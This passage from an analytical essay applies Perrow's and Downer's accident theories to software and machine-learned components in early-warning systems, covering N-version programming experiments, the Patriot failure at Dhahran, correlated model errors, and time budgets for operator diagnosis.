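A method like this answers part of Perrow's pessimism. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, note that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink. In the same way, the first constraint protects people whatever causes the radar to lose the missile. But someone still has to think of the unsafe command and choose the right constraint. Mars Polar Lander is easy to analyse now that analysts know where to look. A harder test would be to have analysts examine a new design, then count how many of its later problems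 they had identified in advance.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Because copies of a program share its mistakes, engineers can use N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and the system uses the output that most versions produce. Early supporters expected separate teams to make different mistakes, so the majority would nearly always be right.

Knight and Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a program much like a warning system. It read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from one specification and agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million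 random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. If the versions failed independently, the expected number of cases in which two or more failed together would be

expected coincidences = n × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

where n is the number of cases, P₀ is the probability that no version fails on a case, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. By the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), that is about 127 cases. Knight and Leveson found 1,255. In 704 of these at least three versions failed, and in two of them eight did.

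The student programmers had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one of them tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Because of this, one version failed 231 tests and another failed 37, all of which were among the 231. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave similar answers.

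The experiment was limited to a single problem and short programs, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted a version as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, though only one of those outputs was the launch decision.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and some of his former students argued that stricter working methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. They added that a NASA group had reached the same conclusion as they had, even though its programs were developed by methods close to those Avizienis recommended.

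Their reply also shows that voting worked, though not nearly as well as it would have if the versions had failed independently. A single version failed in about 700 cases per million on average, and a vote among three versions failed in about 40. Given the versions' individual failure rates, independence would have reduced the second figure to about one.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They varied the AI model, the software around it and the programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was again in geometry. To find the smallest circle containing three points, many programs used the circle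 that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

Ron and colleagues regard voting as useful because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But about 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed about 416 times each on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but almost none that two shared.

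Designers cannot simply multiply two programs' failure rates to find how often both will fail, because the failures may not be independent. Suppose that each program misses one missile in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will miss one missile in a million. If each program misses half of the missiles that the other misses, both will miss one in 2,000, which is 500 times as many.

Redundancy can also add faults, which is Perrow's complaint about safety devices. Leveson describes flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software. All the software problems found in the tests came from the system that managed the redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

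Disagreement between programs is useful to an operator because it shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Sensors that rely on different physics, such as the infrared satellites and radars used in American missile warning, provide a better check. That check is weaker if the data from both pass through the same faulty program.

### The clock at Dhahran

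On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the nearby air base did not engage the missile. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, examined the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, as whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds it multiplied by 0.1, a number that has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), worked out that the computer stored it as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the error was:

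- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total drift: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

After detecting a possible Scud, the system used its speed and the time to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. An error in time moved the gate away from the missile:

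| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances assume a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which makes the final shift about 575 metres. Both GAO's final distance and this one exceed the shift of about 137 metres beyond which the system could not track a target. These distances are errors in where the radar searched, not in where an interceptor went, because the battery never fired one.

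The rounding error alone should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slow by one part in a million, the difference between them is almost exactly right. Skeel found that programmers had added a more accurate conversion while adapting the Patriot to fast missiles. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not add it to all of them. The computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole 0.343-second error remained in the result. The incomplete improvement made a harmless error dangerous, much as Perrow would expect.

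### Was it a normal accident?

On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Patriot's project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to work out that limit.

Army officials released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they told Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the radar's range gate, but did not say how long was too long. They assumed that nobody would run a battery continuously for long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the system every few hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

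In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) blames the gap between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that the failure at Dhahran was not a normal accident because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. This argument is strong but incomplete. Perrow's reply about the earlier warning from Davis-Besse also fits this case, because the message to Patriot users gave the Dhahran crew little help in recognising that it applied to them. American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. The Army learned of the problem because Israeli commanders did use them.

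Even so, Dhahran is a poor example of a normal accident. The programmers had probably not foreseen how the two conversions would interact, but by 11 February the Army had measured the resulting drift, which was easy to extrapolate. A known bug could still contribute to a normal accident if it combined with something unexpected, but here the bug was enough by itself.

The case also shows that one system can be tightly and loosely coupled at once. When the Scud appeared, the crew had very little time and probably no sign that the radar was looking in the wrong place. But the Army had plenty of slack over the previous two weeks. It could have sent a message giving a specific restart interval, such as every eight hours, which the crew could have followed without diagnosing anything.

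### Epistemic accidents

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, John Downer (2010) proposed a category that may suit software better, the epistemic accident. Such an accident happens because engineers held a belief that was false, although they had good reasons for it at the time. Downer thinks these accidents are unavoidable because engineers have to rely on theories and tests that never match the world completely.

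His example is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels with straps meant to stop a tear from spreading, and engineers believed cracks would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Boeing had tested the design by pressurising a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice its intended life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, well bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had spent years in salty air and had poorly bonded sheets of metal. Tiny cracks between its rivets joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

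Perrow's accidents come from rare combinations of failures, so the same one is unlikely to happen twice, and engineers learn little from it about the individual parts. Downer's epistemic accidents can happen without complexity or tight coupling. He expects them to recur until someone corrects the mistaken belief behind them, and to be more common in novel designs than in familiar ones.

Software fits this description. A false assumption in a program is in every copy, so the problem is likely to recur wherever the conditions do. The Israeli Patriots showed the drift two weeks before the battery at Dhahran failed. A correction can also protect every copy, if it arrives in time. Tests are often based on the assumption they should be checking. Boeing chose its test according to what it believed about metal fatigue, and Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write test cases are likely to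 have the same misconceptions as the programmers.

Downer's claim that such accidents are unavoidable depends on the mistaken assumptions having been reasonable. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move every few hours to avoid detection by Soviet forces in Europe, which made long run times seem unlikely. That assumption was much weaker once the Army had placed batteries in fixed positions around the Gulf, and after 11 February it was hard to defend. On Mars Polar Lander, the noise from the legs was already known, but the software's requirements did not account for it. Forgetting that 180 degrees makes a straight line is simply a mistake. In all three cases someone could have corrected the error with knowledge available at the time, so the claim does not apply.

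His category is still more useful than Perrow's for finding many software faults, because engineers who use it examine the assumptions behind a program as well as the number of its connections. Operators can't easily find a false assumption during an alarm, since their training and displays may depend on it too. Engineers have a better chance of finding it beforehand, at least in hand-written code, where they can read each rule and ask what it assumes.

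## What a machine-learned component changes

A trained network contains no written rules for engineers to read, and no single number inside it corresponds to an assumption such as "the battery will move every few hours". This makes false assumptions harder to find before an alarm. Machine learning also affects how faults spread through a warning system and how they appear on the operator's screen.

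### Entangled inputs

Suppose a bedside monitor has three hand-written rules, one each for heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen. The hospital then buys oxygen sensors that read two points too low. The oxygen alarm sounds more often and the other two alarms behave as before, so a nurse can work out which sensor to suspect.

A network could replace the rules and use all three readings to predict whether a patient is getting worse. Because the network combines its inputs, a lower oxygen reading can change how much a fast pulse adds to the score. The new oxygen sensors may then set off alarms for patients whose pulse is slightly high and whose oxygen is fine. The nurse sees one high score, with no sign that the oxygen sensor caused it.

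Combining readings in one model adds interactive complexity, because readings that used to be separate now affect one another. It also hides faults. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, describe a similar change in machine translation. Older programs translated in several steps, and developers could check the result of each step before errors spread to the next. A single network now does the whole translation without those checkpoints. Designers of a warning system could keep some checkpoints by using separate models for detection, tracking and classification, though this might reduce accuracy.

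### Unfamiliar data and confident answers

Ordinary software often stops or reports an error when it receives data it cannot handle. A neural network usually still returns an answer in the normal format, because its arithmetic works on almost any numbers. Distribution shift can therefore make the network less accurate without producing an error message.

Developers train most AI weather models on ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, but a live forecast has to start from whatever estimate of the atmosphere is available at the time. The model produces a complete weather map even when that estimate differs from the training data. According to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the live estimates do differ, and the gap may grow.

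A missile-warning classifier would face a harder version of the problem if an opponent built a new missile. Suppose the classifier has three labels: short-range missile, intercontinental missile and space launch. Classifiers commonly turn a raw score z for each label into a share of the total:

share of label i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all the labels j

A classifier that uses the softmax function to convert raw scores into percentages turns scores of 4, 1 and 0 into 94% for the first label. If a brighter plume doubles all three scores, that figure rises to 99.7%, although brightness may be poor evidence of the missile's type. The percentages always add up to 100%, so if the developers supplied no label for sunlight, the classifier divides the full 100% among its other labels when the object is sunlight on a cloud.

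Both problems hide the fault, and neither tightens coupling unless other software acts on the score. Developers can add a check for unfamiliar data, and *Beyond Confidence* (2025) describes methods that measure how far a new input lies from the training examples. These methods rely on the features the network has learned, so if it has learned to ignore whatever makes the new missile different, the check may miss it too. *Beyond Confidence* also proposes letting the system abstain when it is uncertain. That would make the fault visible, but the operator would still have to classify the object in the time left.

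Researchers disagree about how badly AI models cope with unfamiliar events. *Beyond the record* (2026) explains that a physics-based weather model solves equations that work the same way above a historical record as below it, while an AI model learns from a few decades of past weather. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) derived a result in which AI models underestimate record-breaking events by an amount that grows in proportion to how far the event exceeds the record. They reported the same pattern in tests of ten models.

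Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reply that many earlier comparisons were unfair because they mostly used AI models that give a single forecast, which is in effect an average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect average falls below the extremes. Wessel and colleagues instead tested ensembles, sets of many possible forecasts, on land temperatures in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record heat events were hotter than every forecast in the leading physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext2.

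This is good evidence that AI models do not always fail beyond their training data. However, a simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure on the same measure to between 9% and 16%, though the AI models remained better on most other tests. A record heatwave is also a stronger version of something the models had seen before, whereas a new missile may be unlike anything in a warning system's training data.

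### Retraining

Developers can correct for a distribution shift by retraining the model on newer data, but the new version may make different mistakes. Suppose a coastal radar crew has learned that its classifier mistakes flocks of birds for drones at dawn. Developers retrain it with more recordings of birds, and those false alarms stop, but the new version labels some slow drones as birds. It may be more accurate overall, but the crew has no experience with this mistake.

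Retraining can change a model's behavior substantially. Garg and colleagues report that researchers retrained the weather model GraphCast with the same network and data but a different formula for scoring its errors during training. Its effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. A forecaster who knew which storms the old version tended to smooth away would have had to learn the model's behavior again.

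Models that keep learning in service pose a further risk. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes bursting, a fault in older industrial controllers that adjusted their own settings. A controller would run steadily for a long time, suddenly begin to oscillate, and then return to normal. While the plant was steady, its data varied too little to keep the controller's settings accurate, so they drifted. A missile-warning model that kept learning through years without an attack might drift in a similar way, though this is an analogy from much simpler machines.

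Retraining adds complexity by making the system unfamiliar, and it hides faults from operators who rely on what they learned before. It can also tighten coupling between sites if developers update them all at once. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly formatted update to security software that stopped computers around the world in 2024. That update did not involve retraining, but a bad version of a model could spread in the same way. Developers could restore some slack by updating one site first.

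### Fusion that hides disagreement

Fusion software often gives less weight to a sensor whose data look poor. This keeps the combined picture usable, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not identify the faulty sensor. Suppose the software averages the confidence scores from an infrared satellite and a radar. A result of 0.7 could mean that both gave 0.7, or that one gave 0.99 and the other 0.41. In the second case the disagreement is a good reason to suspect a sensor, but an operator cannot see it from the average.

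The weighting misses some faults. If vibration shifts a sensor on its mounting, all its measurements move together "while each sensor still appears healthy", as Possenti and colleagues put it. Data can also arrive late and look normal. The same researchers' fault simulator includes radar delays of up to two seconds. In that time, a missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second would cover four kilometres, and fusion software might show it as two missiles.

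Possenti and colleagues also list combinations of faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. The symptoms may look like ordinary clutter, and software that checks for single faults may miss such combinations. They resemble the interacting failures Perrow describes, but Possenti and colleagues inferred them from single faults and did not count how often they occur.

Adding a second sensor may help less than expected. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five fusion designs with eight kinds of camera disturbance and three of radar disturbance. Moderate camera disturbances caused severe errors, largely because the designs relied mostly on the camera. The disturbances simulated hostile conditions, so the results do not give a failure rate for normal use.

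Sensor fusion adds complexity by connecting the sensors, and it hides faults by removing signs that the sensors disagree. Hand-written fusion software can do both, but engineers can at least read its weighting rules. Designers can reduce the problem by showing each sensor's own detection beside the combined track.

### Separate channels that make the same mistakes

Two warning channels can use different computers and even different sensors but still share training data or a base model. If engineers train an infrared classifier and a radar classifier on the same archive of past launches, a wrong label in the archive could cause errors in both. Channels may also share a data feed. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that comparing answers from several different models does not remove the risk of a common failure if all of them receive the same faulty data.

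Researchers have recently measured how often models make the same mistakes. The figures most relevant to warning systems come from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false detections as errors. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two detectors from one family, made errors on the same 14.5% of objects. For FCOS and SSD, which differ in design, the figure was 7.1%.

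Each detector in these pairs was wrong about 19% or 20% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, one detector would be wrong on about a fifth of the objects that the other got wrong. Nagao and Machida's figures imply that the actual share was about 77% for the YOLO pair and 36% for FCOS and SSD. Detectors with different designs can still share most of their errors, as SSD and YOLOv5n did, at about 69%.

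Language models also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even if they came from different companies.

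Taking a vote among several models does not always improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

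The comparisons with random guessing probably exaggerate the problem, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Results from exams and forecasts also transfer poorly to radar. Weather forecasting is closer to what a warning system does, but the evidence from it is harder to interpret. Garg and colleagues found that their ten AI models shared about half of their error variance one day ahead and about 60% five days ahead. The models all started from the same estimate of the atmosphere, and some weather can't be predicted by any model. Without a physics-based model in the comparison, nobody can tell how much of the shared error came from shared training.

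Votes among separately written programs showed that voting still has some benefit when failures are not fully independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures this benefit as a fraction of the gain expected if failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of AI-written code in which the gain was less than half of that expected. It warns that buying models from different companies is weak evidence of independence, because the companies train on overlapping public data. It recommends measuring the correlation between the models' failures again after every update.

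### When two channels give the same false alarm

A small shared cause can have a large effect on a cross-check. Suppose each of two channels gives a false alarm on 1% of days. If the alarms are independent, both channels give false alarms on the same day about once in 10,000 days (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's false alarms come from a shared model, which sets off both channels together. Let p be the probability of a false alarm in one channel on a given day, and β the fraction that comes from the shared model. Ignoring the tiny chance that shared and separate false alarms happen on the same day,

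P(both) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about once in 925 days. The result changes quickly with β:

| Share of false alarms from the shared model | Both channels give a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 10,000 days (27 years) |
| 1% | Once in 5,050 days (14 years) |
| 5% | Once in 1,694 days (4.6 years) |
| 10% | Once in 925 days (2.5 years) |
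| 50% | Once in 199 days (6.5 months) |

In the 10% case, the shared model causes about 93% of the double false alarms (0.001 divided by 0.001081). When an operator treats agreement between the channels as strong confirmation and is misled, the cause is therefore usually the shared model, which the cross-check cannot detect. Improving each channel separately hardly helps, because even if engineers halved the false alarms that do not come from the shared model, double false alarms would still happen about once in 980 days.

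Nobody appears to have published β for a real pair of warning channels. The errors that Nagao and Machida's detectors shared suggest that 10% may be optimistic for two models using one image. Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer errors. Measuring β in service would be slow, because in 1,000 days engineers would expect only one double false alarm at β = 10%, and 0.1 if the channels were independent. They could learn more quickly by replaying recorded data and simulated faults through both channels.

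A shared model or data feed adds complexity because it connects channels that look separate. It also hides the fault better than the other mechanisms do, because the operator's usual check appears to confirm the false alarm.

### Applying Perrow to AI

Most of these mechanisms add complexity or hide faults, and few tighten coupling. Coupling depends more on how designers use a fast model. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that automation can remove the slack between actions and speed up events until people cannot intervene. A classifier removes that slack if it sends orders directly to an interceptor, but not if it only advises an operator.

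Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, thinks many AI systems have both of Perrow's properties. They are opaque, and they may act too quickly for a human supervisor to stop an error. After a failure, people may not know whether to blame a sensor, the training data or an attacker. They may also fail to learn from near misses, because nobody is sure what a near miss would look like. Maas allows exceptions where slow institutions carry out the decisions or where everyone involved wants the system to be safe, but neither exception applies on a battlefield.

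Maas argues by analogy, identifying Perrow's properties in AI and inferring that AI will have the same kind of accidents. The precedents include false alarms in American nuclear forces and the crash of Air France flight 447, neither of which involved a machine-learned component. Maas calls the proposed remedies "largely speculative".

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the analogy into a scoring scheme. Analysts rate an AI component's coupling and complexity from 1 to 5, and how easily people can observe its workings and correct its failures from 0 to 5. They also record how soon its output takes effect and how often someone checks it. These are sensible questions about diagnosability, but the scores are judgements, and their value depends on whether high-scoring systems have more accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database and found some malicious intent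 in only eight. That suggests most AI failures are accidental, but it does not show how many came from interacting failures.

Bianchi and colleagues placed the AI of 2023 on Perrow's chart as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected later systems to become tightly coupled. Five years earlier, Maas had already judged many AI applications to be tightly coupled. Neither paper measured coupling, and some of their examples are ordinary component failures. In one, a translation program turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a man's arrest. A single wrong output caused the harm, and a person had time to check it.

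Kroll and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from past disasters, arguing that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand but organisations failed to act because of deadlines, profits and a dislike of bad news. They agree with Leveson that testing the parts separately cannot show that the whole system is safe. One of their AI examples is a real model that used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. This example fits Downer's idea of a false assumption better than Perrow's of interacting failures.

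Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster, which weakens their evidence because organisations also live with many known hazards that never cause one. They are probably right that many AI faults will be foreseeable to someone, but, as at Three Mile Island, that does not mean operators can diagnose them during an alarm.

The measurements of shared errors are stronger evidence than these analogies, but each concerns a single mechanism. No study cited in these papers shows several machine-learning faults combining to cause an accident in a warning system.

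### The case that machine learning adds slack

Machine learning could also make faults in a warning system easier to diagnose. Sensors tend to fail in recognisable ways, and a model that has learned how their readings normally relate could detect a bad one before a human does. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a method for predicting what a robot's perception system would output under each of several possible faults. Comparing those predictions with the actual output can identify the likely cause, and the robot can move in ways that make the faults easier to tell apart. A steerable radar could perhaps do something similar by making an extra scan.

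A model does not necessarily repeat every mistake in its training data, and it can expose errors in its own reference data. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports finding a temperature error in ERA5 with the help of a learned weather model.

Better detectors could also leave operators with fewer false tracks to check. A crew that needs 20 seconds per track would take five minutes to check 15 tracks, but only 100 seconds if ten false ones were removed. Nagao and Machida's results show that combining different models can help, though only a little. The best of their first five detectors scored 0.588 on a standard measure that penalises both false and missed detections. A combination of four, which kept objects that at least half of them found, scored 0.609. Adding a fifth detector reduced the score to 0.559.

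The evidence that machine learning improves early warning is strongest in weather forecasting. Wessel and colleagues found that AI ensembles predicted record heat more reliably than the physics-based ensemble at every lead time they tested, from 12 hours to five days. At three days, record heat occurred about 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, but 0.97 times as often as the AI ensemble WeatherNext2 predicted. AI models can also produce a forecast in minutes on one graphics processor, while a physics-based system needs a supercomputer. Operators could use that speed to diagnose a fault, by rerunning a forecast without a suspect sensor and seeing whether the warning disappears.

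Software can also help explain faults. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which a program gave plain-language reasons for the failures of a simulated household robot. The program was right about 90% of the time, and its explanations helped inexperienced users fix the failures. They also warn that a wrong explanation can cause more confusion than none, as conflicting pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island.

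These advantages are serious, and several rest on direct measurements. They would help diagnosis most if the model that looks for faults used different data from the model that raises the alarm, because the same bad input could otherwise cause errors in both. Any time saved becomes slack only if the organisation leaves it free. If commanders respond to a warning that arrives 30 seconds earlier by acting 30 seconds earlier, or give each operator more tracks to watch, the crew has no more time to find a fault than before.

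## Calculating whether a diagnosis fits the time available

An operator can look for a fault only in the time left after the other steps required before a decision. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four conditions for effective human oversight: time to assess the output, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The summary doesn't include a figure for how much time is enough, but a time budget can give one for a particular system.

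### The time budget

The budget starts with the decision window and subtracts the steps that nobody can skip:

time to diagnose = decision window − processing − reading − deciding and relaying

In a hypothetical case, a radar detects a fast object 180 seconds before it would reach a military base. An interceptor needs the last 60 seconds to reach the object, so the decision window is 120 seconds. The software takes 5 seconds to process the data, the longest that the Pentagon's solicitation for space-threat software would allow. The operator takes 20 seconds to read the display, and the commander takes 25 seconds to decide and relay the order. That leaves 70 seconds to find out whether something is wrong with the warning.

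A check might mean calling up the raw radar return to see whether the object is a reflection from the sea. If each check takes 15 seconds, four fit, with 10 seconds left over. If there are eight equally likely causes and each check confirms or rules out one of them, the chance of finding the right one in time is

checks that fit ÷ possible causes = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

Now the base adds a learned classifier, which brings four new causes of a wrong warning, for a total of 12. Four checks cover a third of these, so the chance of finding the cause falls to 33%. The operator would need six checks, or 90 seconds, to get back to 50%. The classifier would therefore have to raise the alarm 20 seconds earlier to make up for the causes it added.

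Machine learning could also help the operator decide where to look first. If a learned ranking of 12 possible causes puts the true one in the first four 90% of the time, an operator who checks those four will find it 90% of the time. In this example the ranking helps much more than the extra causes hurt, but the 90% is an assumption.

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display of this kind for control rooms. It shows candidate causes with confidence levels, the plant readings that point to each cause, and the time left before the reactor would shut down automatically. Cho and Lee only designed and built the display, so they have no figures for how much time it saves.

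The assumption that all causes are equally likely is unfavorable to the classifier. If the four new causes it adds together produced only 10% of the faults, an operator who checked four of the old causes would still identify the cause 45% of the time.

Testing one cause at a time is also slow. Some checks can rule out half the causes at once, such as finding out whether an independent sensor detects the same object. With such checks, the operator could use three steps to narrow eight causes to one, and four steps to narrow 12 to one. The classifier's extra causes would then add 15 seconds, and the operator would still finish in time, so designers may gain more from better checks than from faster software.

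However, a search by halves works only if every check is right. If each check has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all four are right only 66% of the time. Interactive complexity makes this worse, because one fault may affect several of the readings the operator uses as checks.

### When the ranking is the fault

The ranking itself may be wrong. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably outside their training data and are sensitive to faulty instruments. Models trained in a simulator can also lose accuracy in a real plant. An operator is likely to need help most when an instrument has failed or the situation is new.

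Say that the four new causes are all faults in the model that produces the ranking, and that it never lists them. For the other eight causes it still works 90% of the time. The overall chance is

(8 ÷ 12) × 90% + (4 ÷ 12) × 0% = 60%

This is still better than 33% without a ranking. But whenever the model is at fault, the operator uses all four checks on the wrong causes, and a list presented with high confidence gives them no reason to check others.

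The operator could instead save one check for the model, perhaps by comparing its output with a simple hand-written rule. If that check always exposes a faulty model, and the true cause is among the first three suggestions 85% of the time, the chance rises to

(8 ÷ 12) × 85% + (4 ÷ 12) × 100% = 90%

| Invented case, with time for four checks | Chance of finding the cause in time |
|---|---|
| Eight causes | 50% |
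| Twelve causes | 33% |
| Twelve causes, and a ranking that covers them all | 90% |
| Twelve causes, and a ranking that cannot list its own four faults | 60% |
| The same ranking, with one check saved for the model | 90% |

Reserving time for a check lowers the chance of a timely diagnosis by five percentage points when the model is healthy. On these figures, the check is worthwhile if more than about one fault in 21 lies in the model. This calculation overstates the benefit, since no real check would catch every fault in a model, but a crew that never checks its ranking is assuming that such faults are very rare.

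### Time curves in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long done calculations like these as part of human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to fail at a task. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the first such analysis to work on aircraft weapons at Sandia National Laboratories in the 1950s.

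Two Sandia researchers later wrote the field's standard reference, published in 1983. Guttmann and Swain, in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, included a curve for the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event after a given time. These are the commonly quoted points on its standard version:

| Minutes available | Probability of failing to diagnose the event |
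|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.001 |

An NRC review of the main methods found that the handbook's time curves came from expert judgment rather than measurement. The review also criticised the use of a single curve for all conditions, with only a few factors for adjusting it.

The curve isn't much use for a missile crew, because seventy seconds is close to its left-hand end, where failure is almost certain whatever the display shows. The curve has problems at the other end too. In one of the simulated events Kim and colleagues analysed, all nine crews failed with 100 minutes available, while the curve would put the risk of failure below one in 1,000. Their count also includes wrong responses, but the gap is very large.

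A later NRC method based its time curves on simulator data. It splits a recovery into a diagnosis phase, in which the crew recognises the problem and chooses an action, and an action phase, in which they carry it out. The curves apply only to the diagnosis phase.

*Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Liao, Bone and colleagues, 2012) examines a simplified version of the handbook's method. Analysts used the method to predict how often crews would fail in emergencies, and researchers tested the predictions against real crews. Fourteen European crews worked in a research simulator, and four American crews worked in their own plant's training simulator.

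For one event, an analyst team left diagnosis out of the calculation because the crew would already be following a symptom-based procedure. The team predicted a failure probability of 0.025, but all seven crews failed. If 0.025 had been right and the crews were independent, the chance of all seven failing would have been 0.025⁷, or about six in a trillion.

For a different emergency, the same team included diagnosis and used the time curve. The team predicted a failure probability of 0.312, but none of the seven crews failed. Liao and colleagues mainly blame a pessimistic estimate of the time allowed for diagnosis, combined with the curve. This result is weaker evidence of a bad prediction than the first one, because all seven crews would succeed about 7% of the time even if 0.312 were correct.

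Several of these counts match those in Kim and colleagues' later analysis. The two papers probably share some simulator runs, so they should not count as independent evidence.

The American runs showed that analysts who included diagnosis could still miss difficulties in the smaller steps of a procedure, because the method directed their attention to the main ones. All four crews failed one event, and three failed another.

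SPAR-H, a newer method that Kelly and Boring also teach, has no time curve. It starts with a probability of 0.01 that a crew will get a diagnosis wrong and multiplies it according to the conditions:

| Condition | Multiplier | Probability of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | none | 1 |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 0.1 |
| Extra time | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 | 0.5 |
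| Highly complex situation | 5 | 0.05 |
| Symptom-based procedures | 0.5 | 0.005 |

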